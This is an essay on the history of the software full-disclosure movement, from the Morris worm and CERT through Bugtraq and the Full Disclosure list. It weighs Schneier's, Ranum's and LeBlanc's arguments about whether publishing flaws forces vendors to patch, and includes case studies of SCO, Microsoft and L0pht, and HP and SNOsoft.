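# The full-disclosure movement in software security and its argument that secrecy shields vendors

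## How software flaws were reported before and after Bugtraq

Full disclosure is the practice of publishing the details of a software security flaw to everyone, whether or not a fix exists. It became a movement in the 1990s around Bugtraq, a public mailing list where system administrators, programmers and hackers described flaws they had found, sometimes with working code to exploit them. Supporters argued, among other things, that software companies admitted and fixed flaws only when the details were public. Opponents replied that publication helped attackers. Coordinated disclosure eventually became the usual practice, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the company privately and publishes later, usually when a fix is ready or a deadline passes.

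### Vulnerability, exploit code and patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an attacker do something the system ought to prevent. A classic example is the buffer overflow, in which a program sets aside a fixed space in memory, say 512 bytes, for text arriving over the network, and copies the text in without checking its length. If an attacker sends 600 bytes, the excess spills into neighbouring memory, which includes the address of the instruction to run when the current routine finishes. The attacker can choose the bytes so that they replace this address with one that points into the text just sent, and the computer then runs the instructions the attacker put there.

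Exploit code is a working program that uses a vulnerability to attack a system. In this example, it would assemble those 600 bytes and send them. The vendor, the company or project that makes the software, fixes the vulnerability by releasing a patch, a change to the software. Here the patch might be one added line that rejects any text longer than 512 bytes. A patch protects a machine only after someone installs it there.

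The first large attack on the Internet made use of an overflow of this kind. On 2 November 1988 a self-copying program, later called the Morris worm after its author, began to spread between research computers. The security specialist Huger (1999) recalled in a message to Bugtraq that one way it got in was through a buffer overflow in fingerd, a small program that answered queries about a machine's users. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, estimated that the worm infected up to 6,000 computers within hours, on a network of just over 60,000. Further break-ins followed through a flaw that was already known. GAO found that in one case the vendor had not supplied a patch, and in another the site had not installed the patch the vendor supplied. Delays by both vendors and administrators were therefore documented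 by June 1989, four years before Bugtraq existed.

### Reporting channels from 1988 to 1993

Before Bugtraq, a person who found a vulnerability could report it only to the vendor. Administrators elsewhere then learned nothing until a patch came out, and perhaps not even then, since the vendor could include the fix in an ordinary update without explaining its purpose. People outside the company also couldn't tell how long it had known about the flaw.

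The worm led to a second channel for reporting flaws. Nobody had been responsible for spreading warnings and fixes across the whole network, and William Scherlis of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, proposed a standing "National Computer Infection Action Team". According to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015), a DARPA deputy director and the head of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University agreed on the plan twelve days after the worm struck. In December, DARPA (1988) announced the Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT, whose coordination centre in Pittsburgh is still called CERT/CC. The team was to help sites in an emergency and be the research community's central point for finding and repairing vulnerabilities, with contacts among technical experts, site managers, industry and investigators.

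CERT passed reports on to vendors and published advisories that named the affected software and pointed to patches or workarounds, but generally left out how an attack worked. It was still defending that choice in 2000, arguing in a statement quoted by Government Technology that few people could benefit from exploits compared with the number whom malicious users would harm. Russ Cooper, who ran a sister list to Bugtraq for Windows NT, told the magazine about another grievance, a long-standing suspicion that CERT shared what it learned only with vendors.

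That belief was not wholly fair. CERT's *Sendmail Vulnerability* (1993), an advisory on a widely used program for delivering email, warned that no vendor yet had a patch that fully closed the hole and that administrators should treat every version as vulnerable. The complaint about vagueness is better supported, since CERT itself defended withholding information. *Cashing in on Vaporware*, a hostile essay on the website Attrition.org, describes the options of an administrator who knew that a hole existed but not where. He could shut down functions his users needed, wait weeks for a patch, or search tens of thousands of lines of source code for the fault.

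Administrators who wanted the details could try to join a closed mailing list. One such list had run on and off since before the worm. When Burt took it over (*Unix Security Mailing List reborn*, 1987), he admitted only people who held the root login (the account with full control of a machine) at a commercial, government or educational site, or who had the backing of the administrators between their own machine and such a site. Home computers, bulletin boards and student-run workstations did not qualify. He also complained that over the previous year the list had received only requests to join and no articles about security holes.

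The best known of the closed lists was Zardoz, which Neil Gorsuch ran from 1989 to 1991 and named after his computer. Its first purpose was to warn administrators of serious dangers before these became common knowledge. Gorsuch wrote in *Security mailing list* (1989) that he did not believe in "security through obscurity", the idea that a system is safe as long as outsiders do not know its weaknesses. But he also would not spread cracking methods "to the world at large as soon as they become known", and he considered his list an excellent compromise.

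The compromise depended on vetting applicants. They had to write from an address that Gorsuch could match against a public register of sites. A root login on an unlisted university workstation was not enough, because such machines were so easy to break into that root "doesn't mean much these days". He rejected mail from networks he could not check, and he would not pay for long-distance calls to confirm identities. The typical member ran a large educational or commercial site or handled security for a large vendor, though Gorsuch made exceptions. Members received explanations of specific holes together with the fixes. Officially, nobody else received anything, but the postings circulated among hackers, who prized the list's archives. An administrator who failed the vetting could therefore know less about his own machines than the people attacking them.

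### Bugtraq

Scott Chasin started Bugtraq on 5 November 1993, the day after CERT's sendmail advisory. Anyone could subscribe, and at first no one moderated the posts. Goerzen and Coleman, in *From subversives to CEOs*, a history based partly on interviews with hackers, describe early exchanges in which people writing from NASA, the research organisation MITRE and the University of Florida corresponded with people writing from hackers' private domains. In his welcome message, Chasin ruled out breaking into systems as a subject and wrote that the list was for "defining, recognizing, and preventing use of security holes and risks".

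The first message in the Bugtraq archive shows how the list differed from earlier reporting. On 11 November CERT had issued an advisory about xterm, a program that provides a command window on Unix systems, with *xterm Vendor Status* (CERT, 1993) as a supplement. Five days later Peter Shipley posted to Bugtraq under the advisory's number and gave readers a way to exploit the flaw. Bartholomew (1993) thanked him the same day for giving exactly the information he wanted "without a bunch of legal noise". He also wished for posts that readers could paste into an automated testing system. Administrators can use exploit code defensively in this way, running it against their own machines to learn whether they are vulnerable, and again after patching to learn whether the patch works.

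*Message from the moderator* (Chasin, 1995) restated Bugtraq's charter, which was to discuss holes in Unix systems in detail, including how an attacker could use each one and how to close it. Three months later, *From the moderator* (Chasin, 1995) listed what members could post: exploit programs, patches, workarounds, and their own experiences of dealing with vendors and security organisations. A vendor's slowness was therefore a proper subject for a post. The guidelines did not require anyone to wait for a patch. Posters could tell the vendor first, and by 1999 the list encouraged them to do so and many did, according to Rauch in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*

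Bugtraq's openness brought a good deal of chatter. Chasin removed 43 subscribers in two days in May 1995, and on 5 June he began to moderate the list because of the "ridiculous amount of noise" (Chasin 1995, *MESSAGE FROM MODERATOR*). Goerzen and Coleman add that moderation later kept out worse things, such as credit card numbers and exploit code containing hidden Trojan horses.

In May 1996, with Chasin unavailable and the list silent for some time, Elias Levy took over under the name Aleph One. His announcement, *BUGTRAQ IS BACK* (Aleph One, 1996), kept the charter and rules unchanged, so subscribers could still post exploit programs. He moderated the list until October 2001, and most of its growth came during those years. Bugtraq had 2,500 subscribers in May 1995. *Happy New Years from BugTraq* (Aleph One, 1998) counted more than 16,000, ten thousand more than a year earlier, and *Administrivia*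 (Levy, 2000) reported more than 40,000 in February 2000.

Levy approved messages by hand, so few went out when other work kept him away. He accepted reports of new vulnerabilities but normally rejected reports of break-ins and viruses, unless an outbreak was widespread. Levy (2000) explained that a flaw in a single website was better taken up with its operator, and that he approved such reports only when the flaw affected enough users. In July 1999 he moved the list to SecurityFocus, a new company he had co-founded. In *Administrivia*, Aleph One (1999) promised that he would remain moderator under the same rules, and that the company would offer a free, searchable database of vulnerabilities built from five years of Bugtraq posts and other lists.

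People at SecurityFocus gave different accounts of the effects of this publishing. Huger, who was planning a paper on the question, thought the list's effect had been large, "both positive and negative". By his account, buffer overflows became common on Bugtraq only after someone posted one for the program splitvt in 1995. Dozens of exploits followed, all built on the same shell code, the block of instructions that an attacker plants in the victim's memory. A tutorial by Levy then led to another family of exploits. Rauch, a founder of the company, wrote in the same year that open discussion had taught programmers to avoid the mistake, and that new overflow exploits had fallen from ten a week to a trickle. He gave no count to support this. Both accounts can be true, since the same posts could have taught attackers first and programmers later.

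### The Full Disclosure list and the end of Bugtraq

By 2002 some subscribers thought Bugtraq had got worse. In July of that year Len Rose set up a rival list with lighter moderation and named it Full Disclosure, after the practice. The antivirus company Symantec completed its purchase of SecurityFocus the following month. The new list attracted people partly because it was faster. According to its entry in the *Security Mailing List Archive*, fresh vulnerabilities sometimes appear on the list hours or days before they clear Bugtraq's queue. Full Disclosure's administrator closed it in March 2014 after a legal threat. Gordon Lyon, author of the network scanner Nmap, revived it within weeks. eWeek's *Full-Disclosure Security List Is Reborn* quotes his reason, that mailing lists are harder to "censor or quietly alter" than posts on company sites. In May 2026 Apple was publishing notices of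 its own security flaws on the list, which vendors had once resented.

According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security*, Bugtraq faded because vendors began to work with researchers and pay them for reports. The list fell silent in January 2021. The researcher Jonathan Brossard bought the name and, as Bugtraq (2026) announced, relaunched the list that August.

### The range of disclosure practices

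A person who finds a vulnerability has to decide how much information to release, to whom and when, to use the terms in CERT/CC's current guide. Five practices cover most of what people do.

| Practice | What the finder does | What an ordinary administrator gains |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | Tells nobody who would repair the flaw; may keep it for attacks | Nothing |
| Disclosure to the vendor only | Reports privately and never publishes | A patch, if the vendor makes one |
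| Coordinated disclosure | Reports privately, then publishes when a patch is ready or a deadline passes | Usually a patch and an explanation together |
| Publication of details | Describes to everyone where the flaw lies and what triggers it | Enough to judge the risk and perhaps devise a workaround |
| Publication with exploit code | Adds a working program | A ready-made test, which attackers also have |

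The rows overlap because a researcher can wait for the patch and then publish full details, including exploit code. People have used "full disclosure" loosely for either of the last two rows. Rauch insisted that it meant spreading information about vulnerabilities, not publishing exploits, although he granted that posts often included them. The charter of the list his company hosted had invited exploits from the early years.

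The difference matters because a description leaves the attacker more work than finished exploit code does. Someone who reads that a program copies network text into a 512-byte space without checking its length still has to find the right address to overwrite and write instructions that will run on the target machine. In the 1990s few people could do that. Anyone who can start a program can use finished exploit code, and the splitvt case suggests that other attackers can take it apart and reuse the pieces against different software. But some attacks need only a line or two of commands, so an accurate description of the flaw already amounts to an exploit.

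Route Fifty's *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days* (2000) reported that under its new policy CERT would make vulnerabilities public even without a patch, but would still not distribute details of exploits. Much of the later statistical evidence on disclosure concerns vulnerabilities published without exploit details, so its findings on the speed of patches or the number of attacks do not automatically apply to a Bugtraq post with a working exploit program attached.

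## The argument that secrecy protects vendors

Bugtraq's rules let members post exploit programs and describe their dealings with slow vendors, but did not explain why publication should make a vendor act. The best-known explanation comes from Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who founded the security company Counterpane. In the November 2001 issue of his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, he answered *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001), in which Scott Culp, a Microsoft manager, had blamed published vulnerability details for a series of computer worms. Schneier restated his argument more briefly in *Debating Full Disclosure* (2007), one of three opposing essays that the website CSOOnline published together. Rauch had already made part of the same argument in 1999. Their combined argument has five premises.

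1. A vulnerability costs the people who use the software much more than it costs the vendor.
2. While the flaw stays secret it costs the vendor almost nothing, whereas a patch costs money.
3. If someone announces the flaw without proof, the vendor can dismiss it as theoretical.
4. Attackers may find the flaw on their own, so secrecy does not reliably protect users.
5. Publication of the details brings the vendor bad publicity, and the vendor can repair its reputation only by releasing a patch.

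Schneier concluded that vendors routinely fix flaws only because of full disclosure, and that users are usually better off with it.

### The premises

An externality is a cost that falls on people other than the party whose decision causes it. Suppose a flaw in a mail program lets an intruder copy a law firm's files. The firm loses its clients' secrets, but the vendor has already sold the program. Schneier complained that software vendors escaped the product liability law that covers other manufacturers. Ben Liddicott, a reader of his blog, objected that this is not an externality. He argued that buyers who expect attacks will pay less, so the vendor bears the cost through its price, which leaves out only harm to outsiders, such as when a hijacked machine attacks other networks. Liddicott's point holds if buyers can tell safe software from unsafe. When vendors keep their flaws secret, buyers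 mostly can't, so the price reflects little of the risk.

The evidence that secret flaws went unrepaired consists of recollections. In Schneier's account, CERT published nothing until the vendor had a fix, so the vendor had no reason to hurry and many vulnerabilities stayed open for years. CERT did not always wait, as its 1993 sendmail advisory shows. But Adam Shostack, another security researcher, recalled in *I Am So A Dinosaur…* a report that sat with Sun and CERT for two years in the early 1990s despite many signs that attackers were using the flaw.

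Publicity matters to the argument because it hurts the vendor itself. Schneier wrote that a smart vendor treats a vulnerability mainly as a public-relations problem, so users who want patches have to make that problem worse. Rauch, by contrast, denied that full disclosure was about embarrassing vendors and said its sole purpose was to equip people to judge their own risks and act. An administrator who knows of an unpatched flaw can switch off the affected service immediately, which would be a reason to publish even if every vendor worked as fast as it could.

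Whether full disclosure leaves users better off still depends on how much damage attackers do before and after publication. Schneier pictured this as a "window of exposure", the area under a graph of the danger from one vulnerability over time. The danger rises when somebody discovers the flaw, rises further as word spreads and someone announces it, and jumps by orders of magnitude when someone writes an automatic tool to exploit it. It falls after the patch, though never to zero, because many machines stay unpatched. Defenders of secrecy try to keep the curve low, while supporters of full disclosure accept a higher curve in the hope of bringing it down sooner.

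A hypothetical example shows when publishing a flaw reduces break-ins. Suppose a few attackers know a secret flaw and break into one machine a day, and the vendor takes 300 days to release a patch. That makes 300 break-ins. If publishing the details raises the rate to ten a day but gets the patch released in 20 days, the total falls to 200. If a ready-made attack tool raises the rate to 100 a day, the total over the same 20 days is 2,000, and the vendor would have to release the patch in under three days for publication to result in fewer break-ins than secrecy. If no attacker knew of the flaw or would have found it, secrecy would have done users no harm.

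The argument therefore depends largely on how often attackers learn of secret flaws. Rauch gave two reasons to think this was common. Attackers often had an exploit for months or years before anyone told the vendor, and exploits tended to surface between the private report and the patch. Those later exploits may come from leaks or from rediscovery, in which someone else independently finds the same vulnerability. Vendors can't prevent rediscovery, though they can try to prevent leaks. In *Full Disclosure is a necessary evil*, Levy (2001) thought leaks inevitable in any closed group of the size that critics were proposing, since some people who worked for security companies also moved in the underground. He also pointed to a worm that exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server even though nobody had published the flaw's details.

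David LeBlanc of Microsoft disagreed about rediscovery. In *Attackers, Vuln Finders and Exploits* (2007), he dismissed as "hogwash" the notion that once one person has found a flaw, everyone else will find it too. He allowed that people sometimes make the same discovery at about the same time, but said that more often they don't. In a Cambridge dissertation, Ozment found strong anecdotal evidence that independent rediscovery occurs, but such evidence can't show how often.

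The rate at which people independently find the same flaw has probably risen since 2007. Schneier (2026), in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, posted the abstract of an article by Melissa Hathaway, who writes that AI models can now identify exploitable vulnerabilities on their own at unprecedented speed and scale. Two people who run similar models over the same code seem likelier to find the same flaw than two people who read it by hand. A fix can also reveal a secret flaw. Jeff Kaufman's *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (2026) describes a serious bug that a developer fixed quietly in public code, hoping that nobody would see its significance for a few days. An outsider noticed the change, worked out its purpose and made it public. Levy warned in 2001 that updates to open-source products by their nature reveal the flaws they close.

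### Three claims about the effects of publication

Supporters of full disclosure often treat three claims as one: that publication speeds up patches, makes vendors admit flaws, and lets buyers judge products. Each can be true without the others, since a vendor might patch a flaw quickly without admitting it, or admit a flaw and leave it unpatched for a year.

Publication can speed up a patch only if the vendor could have moved faster but chose not to, and if customers or journalists care enough for delay to hurt the vendor. Weld Pond, a pseudonymous member of the hacker group L0pht, compared vendors' responses in *Do security holes demand full disclosure?*, published after the 2000 DEF CON hacking conference. He had talked to researchers who never intended to publish, and vendors responded to them very differently than to L0pht. Microsoft and Lotus had lately been fixing the flaws he reported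 within two weeks. He gave no waiting times for the other researchers and did not compare the seriousness of the flaws, and L0pht's fame may have helped. Still, this is close to the right comparison, because the two groups differed in whether they would publish.

Exploit code adds little if the vendor already accepts the report, since a precise description of the fault is enough to repair it. In *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Protects Users* (2007), one of the three essays on CSOOnline, Mark Miller, director of Microsoft's Security Response Center, granted that publication can bring an update sooner. But the update may be worse. Given time, his engineers reproduced a flaw on every supported platform, searched the surrounding code for similar mistakes and tested the result. After publication they cut these steps short, because attacks could begin within days or hours. If a patch misses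 a similar flaw nearby, customers have to install a second patch.

Exploit code matters most to the claim that publication makes vendors admit flaws. This claim assumes that vendors would otherwise deny them and that outsiders can settle the dispute once they have the evidence. According to Schneier, a vendor could answer a vague announcement by denying that the flaw was real, and a technical description without code by calling the flaw only theoretical. He accused Microsoft of doing both until someone demonstrated a flaw with working code. LeBlanc, who had little sympathy for Schneier's view, had met the same response elsewhere. The one time he published a flaw before a fix existed, the vendor had told him that buffer overruns could not be exploited on Windows.

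Publishing exploit code adds little when a full description of the flaw is already enough to exploit it. But when a vendor disputes that a buffer overflow is dangerous, a program that uses it to take over the machine proves that it is.

Schneier also thought that demonstration code was the only way to verify that a patch works. Marcus Ranum, a firewall designer and the most persistent critic of full disclosure, denied that administrators needed it. In *The Network Police Blotter* (2000), his column in USENIX's magazine, he wrote that a testing tool could nearly always detect a vulnerability without exploiting it, for instance by reporting that a program needed an upgrade. Such a check shows an administrator whether the vendor's patch is installed, but it will report no problem even if the patch is faulty.

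Schneier wanted researchers to publish code for demonstration, but he agreed with Culp that distributing easy-to-use exploits was irresponsible and possibly criminal. He admitted that the line between the two was unclear, and the splitvt exploit had shown that turning a demonstration into a tool could take little work. In doubtful cases, he said, he would rather release the information.

To judge products, buyers don't need exploit code, but they do need a record of which products had which flaws, how serious the flaws were and how long each vendor took to fix them. The record has to treat competitors alike, and buyers need an alternative to switch to. Schneier (2004), in *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, compared such a record to public reports of telephone outages, which let customers choose the more reliable company and so push all companies to improve. The comparison is imperfect because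 nobody can count undiscovered flaws the way a telephone company can count its outages. A long list of published flaws may mean that the code is bad or that many people have examined it. LeBlanc wrote that Microsoft found far more flaws internally than outsiders reported, and any that it fixed without announcing them would be missing from the list.

Buyers are worse off when the details of a flaw are not public. Schneier gave the example of Intel's video encryption system. Niels Ferguson reported a flaw in it but withheld the details because he feared prosecution under US copyright law. Intel called the flaw theoretical, and prospective buyers had to decide whom to believe without being able to check.

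### Ranum's and LeBlanc's objections

In a 2000 column, Ranum attacked the idea that publishing vulnerabilities forces vendors to act. Some vendors care about security and issue patches anyway, he wrote, so public humiliation merely insults them. For vendors that don't care, it is a "flea-bite". He cited Microsoft as an example of both, since it had patched some holes quickly but left the Windows authentication scheme so weak that a well-known tool easily defeated it.

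This division leaves out the vendor Schneier had in mind, which has no fixed attitude to security and patches when delay would cost more than a fix. Ranum came close to allowing for such vendors. He thought that in some cases vendors probably would not act responsibly unless forced to, and he wanted to hold them accountable for knowingly releasing software that put customers at risk. Schneier also wanted vendors to be liable, and he regarded full disclosure as the only available way to pressure them until they were. The two men agreed on much about vendors, but Ranum objected to researchers applying the pressure on their own authority and harming ordinary users who took no part in the dispute and did not know how to protect themselves.

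Ranum also doubted that published exploits frightened people into installing patches. A study by Dan Farmer had found that more than 60% of Internet sites ran web servers with documented holes. Ranum suggested that researchers who wanted to help could announce an exploit two or three weeks before releasing it and tell people to turn the software off. A few did, but most posts included the exploit tool.

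Rauch and Ranum gave conflicting accounts of whether programmers learned from disclosure. Rauch reported that new buffer-overflow exploits had slowed to a trickle. Less than a year later, Ranum wrote that a huge number of current exploits were of this type, twelve years after the Morris worm. Weld Pond, who argued for disclosure, also listed buffer overflows among the mistakes that kept recurring. Neither Ranum nor Weld Pond supplied a count, but Rauch's claim looks doubtful because both a critic and a supporter of disclosure contradicted it.

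Ranum (2007) returned to the subject in *The Vulnerability Disclosure Game*, with a decade of results to judge. He granted that Microsoft, Oracle and others had spent huge sums on security, but thought the rate of new vulnerabilities was "pretty much a constant". He concluded that disclosure had never been about better software. Instead, he argued, it got consultants brief appearances on television and let start-ups promote themselves without a marketing budget. It had also created a grey market in which researchers sold new attacks to the higher bidder, whether a security company or a maker of spyware.

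Schneier had addressed the question of motives six years earlier. He too was tired of companies that published flaws to sell their products, but he argued that a selfish motive did not make the information bad. Motives do matter when they tempt researchers to exaggerate a flaw or to publish before users can protect themselves. This is a good reason to distrust some announcements and object to the timing of others, but whether vendors respond to publication is a separate question.

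Ranum's objection is weaker because he gave no figures for the constant rate. Ozment found evidence that people were detecting vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, a free operating system, at a decreasing rate, though a single project known for its care over security is a poor guide to commercial software. Even a constant rate would count only against the hope that disclosure makes vendors write better programs in the first place. Pat Cahalan, another reader of Schneier's blog, conceded that this hope had failed but argued that disclosure still forced vendors to fix individual flaws. Weld Pond had said much the same in 2000, writing that publication could document mistakes but could not make developers learn from them or test more thoroughly.

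LeBlanc thought that Ranum and Schneier were both at least partly wrong. He argued against Ranum that users would be no safer if every publicity-seeking researcher quit, because many more people were finding flaws in secret, to use or to sell, and the published ones were "a drop in the bucket". This can be reconciled with his doubts about rediscovery if software contains so many flaws that different people mostly find different ones. In that case, attackers are fairly unlikely to find any particular secret flaw, but repairing it also does little good because they have plenty of others.

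LeBlanc disagreed with Schneier and argued that vendors do fix secret flaws. He knew as an insider that Microsoft fixed vulnerabilities nobody else had found, and even code that only resembled a vulnerability. OpenBSD's developers fixed every bug they found without asking whether it was dangerous. LeBlanc added that a vendor already has a strong reason to work on security if criminals are attacking its customers.

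These examples refute Schneier's statement that full disclosure is the *only* reason vendors routinely patch, but they are less useful for judging how vendors would behave if researchers could not publish, because by 2007 Microsoft had faced disclosure on Bugtraq for more than a decade. LeBlanc accepted that some vendors might once have needed the pressure. His cost estimates also support Schneier's case. A researcher might spend a few thousand dollars to find a flaw, while the vendor spent tens or hundreds of thousands to develop, test and release a fix, and customers spent still more to install it. Such costs give a vendor a motive to delay any fix that nobody is demanding.

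LeBlanc's final piece of evidence was his own experience. He had reported flaws to vendors for years and had only once published one without a fix, and vendors had still fixed many of them. But those vendors could not be sure that he would stay silent.

### Publication and the threat of publication

In August 2006 David Maynor and Jon Ellch showed the Black Hat security conference a video of themselves taking over an Apple laptop through a wireless card, but declined to name the card. Schneier (2006), in *Faux Disclosure*, linked to an essay that criticised them for holding back. His post included the sentence "Full disclosure is the only thing that forces vendors to fix security problems." A blogger signing as Arthur replied in *"Faux" Disclosure* on Emergent Chaos, a group blog founded by Shostack. Arthur argued that vendors act because of the threat of full disclosure and its likely effect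 on their customers, and that if a vendor is already working on a patch in good time, publishing before the patch is ready only hurts users.

Shostack's own views were closer to Schneier's. He believed that over time disclosure was better than hiding vulnerabilities, and that people should adjust the practice to reduce the pain it caused. When he found a weakness in a company's security protocol in 1996, he told the company only after his paper had gone to press, so that the company would have less chance to make him withdraw the paper.

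The security analyst Rich Mogull reached Arthur's conclusion from a more pessimistic view of vendors. In *The 3 Dirty Little Secrets of Disclosure* (2006), he wrote that full disclosure clearly helps attackers, but that without the threat of it many vendors would hide flaws and avoid the expense of patching. A few months later, in a passage quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Full Disclosure == Torture* (2007), he argued for keeping full disclosure as a last resort against the least responsive vendors. He thought researchers who released exploit code every day would only make vendors more stubborn and let them portray their critics as rogues.

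Schneier conceded part of this in a January 2007 essay. He wrote that software companies and some researchers had devised "responsible disclosure", now usually called coordinated disclosure, on the idea that threatening to publish is almost as good as publishing. He called it a good idea, but one that "remains a good idea only as long as full disclosure is the threat". This position is weaker than the 2006 sentence, since it allows that a vendor may fix a flaw before anyone publishes its details. It was not wholly new for him, since in 2001 he had wanted researchers to give the vendor a few weeks' notice of publication and then keep to the date.

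A threat works only if the vendor believes it. The researcher has to be willing to publish, the date has to be firm, and the vendor must be unable to block publication in court. Ian G., commenting as Iang under Arthur's post, thought these conditions would seldom hold. He argued that any delay opens a negotiation, which the researcher and the public will lose because the researcher is usually much smaller than the vendor. He preferred to "disclose it all, now" and accept the consequences.

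A reader of Schneier's essay who signed as nedu argued that coordinated disclosure has a different weakness, which is that its success weakens the threat of publication it relies on. Once most researchers wait for the vendor, anyone who publishes without waiting looks irresponsible, perhaps even to a judge. Something like this happened in January 2015, when Google published a flaw at its announced deadline, two days before a planned patch, and Microsoft (2015) complained that the decision felt like a "gotcha".

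If the threat of publication prompts most patches, comparing published flaws with unpublished ones will understate the effect of disclosure. Vendors will have patched many of the unpublished flaws because they expected publication. It is more informative to compare vendors who face a credible publication date with vendors who face none, as in Weld Pond's account of researchers who would never publish.

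The threat of publication may get a patch written, but if the researcher then stays silent, the vendor never has to admit how serious the flaw was or how long it took to respond, and buyers lack the information to compare vendors. Coordinated disclosure gives buyers that information only because the researcher still publishes at the end.

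## What individual cases show about vendors

By November 1994, subscribers to the Bugtraq mailing list were arguing about whether disclosure made vendors act. Some thought they could settle the question by matching recent disclosures with the patches that followed. Gene Spafford (1994), a computer scientist at Purdue University, replied that two or three instances prove nothing, and that one event can follow another without being caused by it. He gave the example of pigeons, which will learn to peck at a key if food happens to appear a few times when they do. He agreed that some vendors could do a much better job, but thought that blunders and overwork probably explained more of their failures than bad intent did.

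Case histories are more useful when they date the vendor's first notice of the flaw, its public statements, the flaw's publication and the patch. Documents from the time give most of these dates for disputes involving Microsoft, Hewlett-Packard and Cisco, and a few for the Unix vendor SCO.

### SCO, 1994

Spafford was writing in a thread about a notice dated 12 November 1994, in which a group called 8lgm described a flaw in prwarn, a program in SCO's version of Unix. A blog post on the history of disclosure, flyingpenguin's *The Beginning Wasn't Full-Disclosure*, quotes a message from the following month by someone who had sent CERT a paper about an SCO flaw through SCO's contact there. SCO had already issued fixes, but the writer refused to publish the details until administrators in distant places had time to hear about the problem and other vendors had time to check whether their own code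 had the same fault.

SCO patched a flaw while the details were still private. But 8lgm had just published a notice about the company's software, so SCO already faced the threat of publication.

The same blog post mentions a notice in which Hewlett-Packard warned its customers about SATAN before the program came out. SATAN, by Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema, was a free program that scanned machines for known holes. In flyingpenguin's view, it changed vendors' behaviour more than individual disclosures did, because anyone could now test a vendor's product at any time.

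### Microsoft and L0pht, 1997

The dispute over passwords in Windows NT began in public in March 1997, when the free-software developer Jeremy Allison released pwdump, a program that let anyone with administrator's rights copy all the password hashes out of NT's user database. A hash is a scrambled form of a password that nobody can read directly but that an attacker can use to test guesses. Lange (1997), in *'Utility tool' can crack user passwords*, reported on 31 March that several experts had verified the code.

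Mike Nash, a Microsoft marketing director for NT, acknowledged a security flaw to the trade paper EE Times, without elaborating on a possible fix. But a company statement that Goerzen and Coleman quote denied that the problem was a flaw in NT and stressed the importance of protecting administrator accounts.

On 11 April, mudge (1997) announced L0phtCrack in *L0pht Advisory*. The program worked out passwords from the copied hashes, and it could do so quickly because NT kept an old type of hash, the LAN Manager (LM) hash, for compatibility with earlier Microsoft products. The LM hash turned all letters into capitals and scrambled the two halves of a 14-character password separately. For a password made only of letters, an attacker therefore had to search two sets of about 8 billion possibilities each, instead of one set of about 60 billion billion.

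By mid-July Microsoft had released SYSKEY, an update that encrypted the stored password hashes more strongly. L0pht responded with version 1.5 of its program, which could work from recorded network logins instead of the stored hashes. When a user logs in over a network, the server sends a random number and the user's computer returns an answer calculated from the hash, so anyone who records the exchange can test password guesses against it. On 15 July L0pht (1997) told Bugtraq that Microsoft now had a "fix" based on L0pht's information, but that it knew of no sites able to deploy it widely. In another post L0pht complained that SYSKEY had missed the real problem and was meant to save face.

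Microsoft's public tone had changed by then. Goerzen and Coleman describe a dinner in Las Vegas that July between Microsoft employees and three of their critics, after which an NT marketing director told EE Times that "the hackers do a service". Mudge, one of the three, said he had nearly walked out. The old hash remained in use, however. Swoyer (1997) reported that September in *Backward Compatibility Keeps NT 5.0 Vulnerable* that both analysts and hackers saw compatibility with older systems as a danger to the next version of NT. Rubens (2008) was still warning administrators that November, in *Using Ophcrack to Crack the LM Hash Vulnerability*, about LM hashes on Windows machines "all over the world".

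Exploit code and press coverage seem to have pushed Microsoft to act here, since it had denied the flaw but then released two updates for it within four months. But neither update removed the underlying weakness, which was still present eleven years later. Schneier's argument assumes that a vendor can repair its reputation only with a patch. The NT case suggests that a patch against the published tool may be enough, even if a slightly different tool can still exploit the flaw. L0pht had to publish a second exploit to show that the first update was inadequate.

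Goerzen and Coleman credit years of such campaigns for Bill Gates's 2002 decision to make security Microsoft's highest priority. The campaigns probably contributed, but Code Red and other worms had also struck Microsoft's customers during those years.

### Hewlett-Packard and SNOsoft, 2002

In April 2002, SNOsoft, a small Massachusetts research group, told Hewlett-Packard about 22 vulnerabilities it had found in Tru64, a Unix system that HP acquired with Compaq that year. The group hoped that HP would hire it to look for more, according to *HP, Bug-Hunters Declare Truce* (Zetter, 2002). In *HP Exploit Suit Threat Has Holes* (McWilliams, 2002), SNOsoft co-founder Adriel Desautels said that HP did not take the reports seriously until the group wrote proof-of-concept code, after which "their attitude changed". If he was right, HP's attitude changed before the code was made public.

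During the negotiations, HP asked by email what SNOsoft would charge to share its findings under a confidentiality agreement, and later accused the group of extortion. Desautels admitted that his own message could have been read as extortion. He also complained that HP had stalled him to gain time for its own research, since three weeks after inviting him to draft a contract it released information on 17 vulnerabilities, some of which SNOsoft had also found. His complaint partly helps HP's case, because it means the company was working on the flaws before anyone at SNOsoft published them.

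HP then asked SNOsoft to report through CERT and to withhold exploit code for 45 days, which the two sides later extended to 55. SNOsoft normally allowed about eight days. HP received notice of one of the flaws on 12 July, according to *HP Tru64 UNIX "uux" contains buffer overflow (SSRT2275)* (Finlay, 2002).

A week later a researcher who worked with the group broke the agreement. His 19 July post to Bugtraq, *tru64 proof of concept /bin/su non-exec bypass* (phased, 2002), linked to exploit code for su, a command that lets one user take on the privileges of another. SNOsoft said he had acted without permission, and the company that ran Bugtraq deleted its copy of the code at the group's request. HP said it had first heard of this flaw on 18 July, a date SNOsoft disputed.

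HP's first public response was a legal threat. On 29 July a vice president wrote to SNOsoft that it could face fines of up to $500,000 and five years in prison. He cited computer crime law and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law that restricts tools for defeating copy protection. McCullagh broke the story the next day in *Security warning draws DMCA threat* (2002) and thought this was the first use of the DMCA against computer security research. Copyright holders had already used the law in other areas, most famously when Adobe persuaded prosecutors to charge a Russian programmer who had written software to unscramble e-books.

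HP's chief executive received many complaints, including some from HP employees. The Register's *HP withdraws DMCA threat* (2002) reported that the company withdrew the threat on 1 August and promised a fix within 48 hours. HP later gave 1 August as the date of the patch, 13 days after the exploit appeared on Bugtraq.

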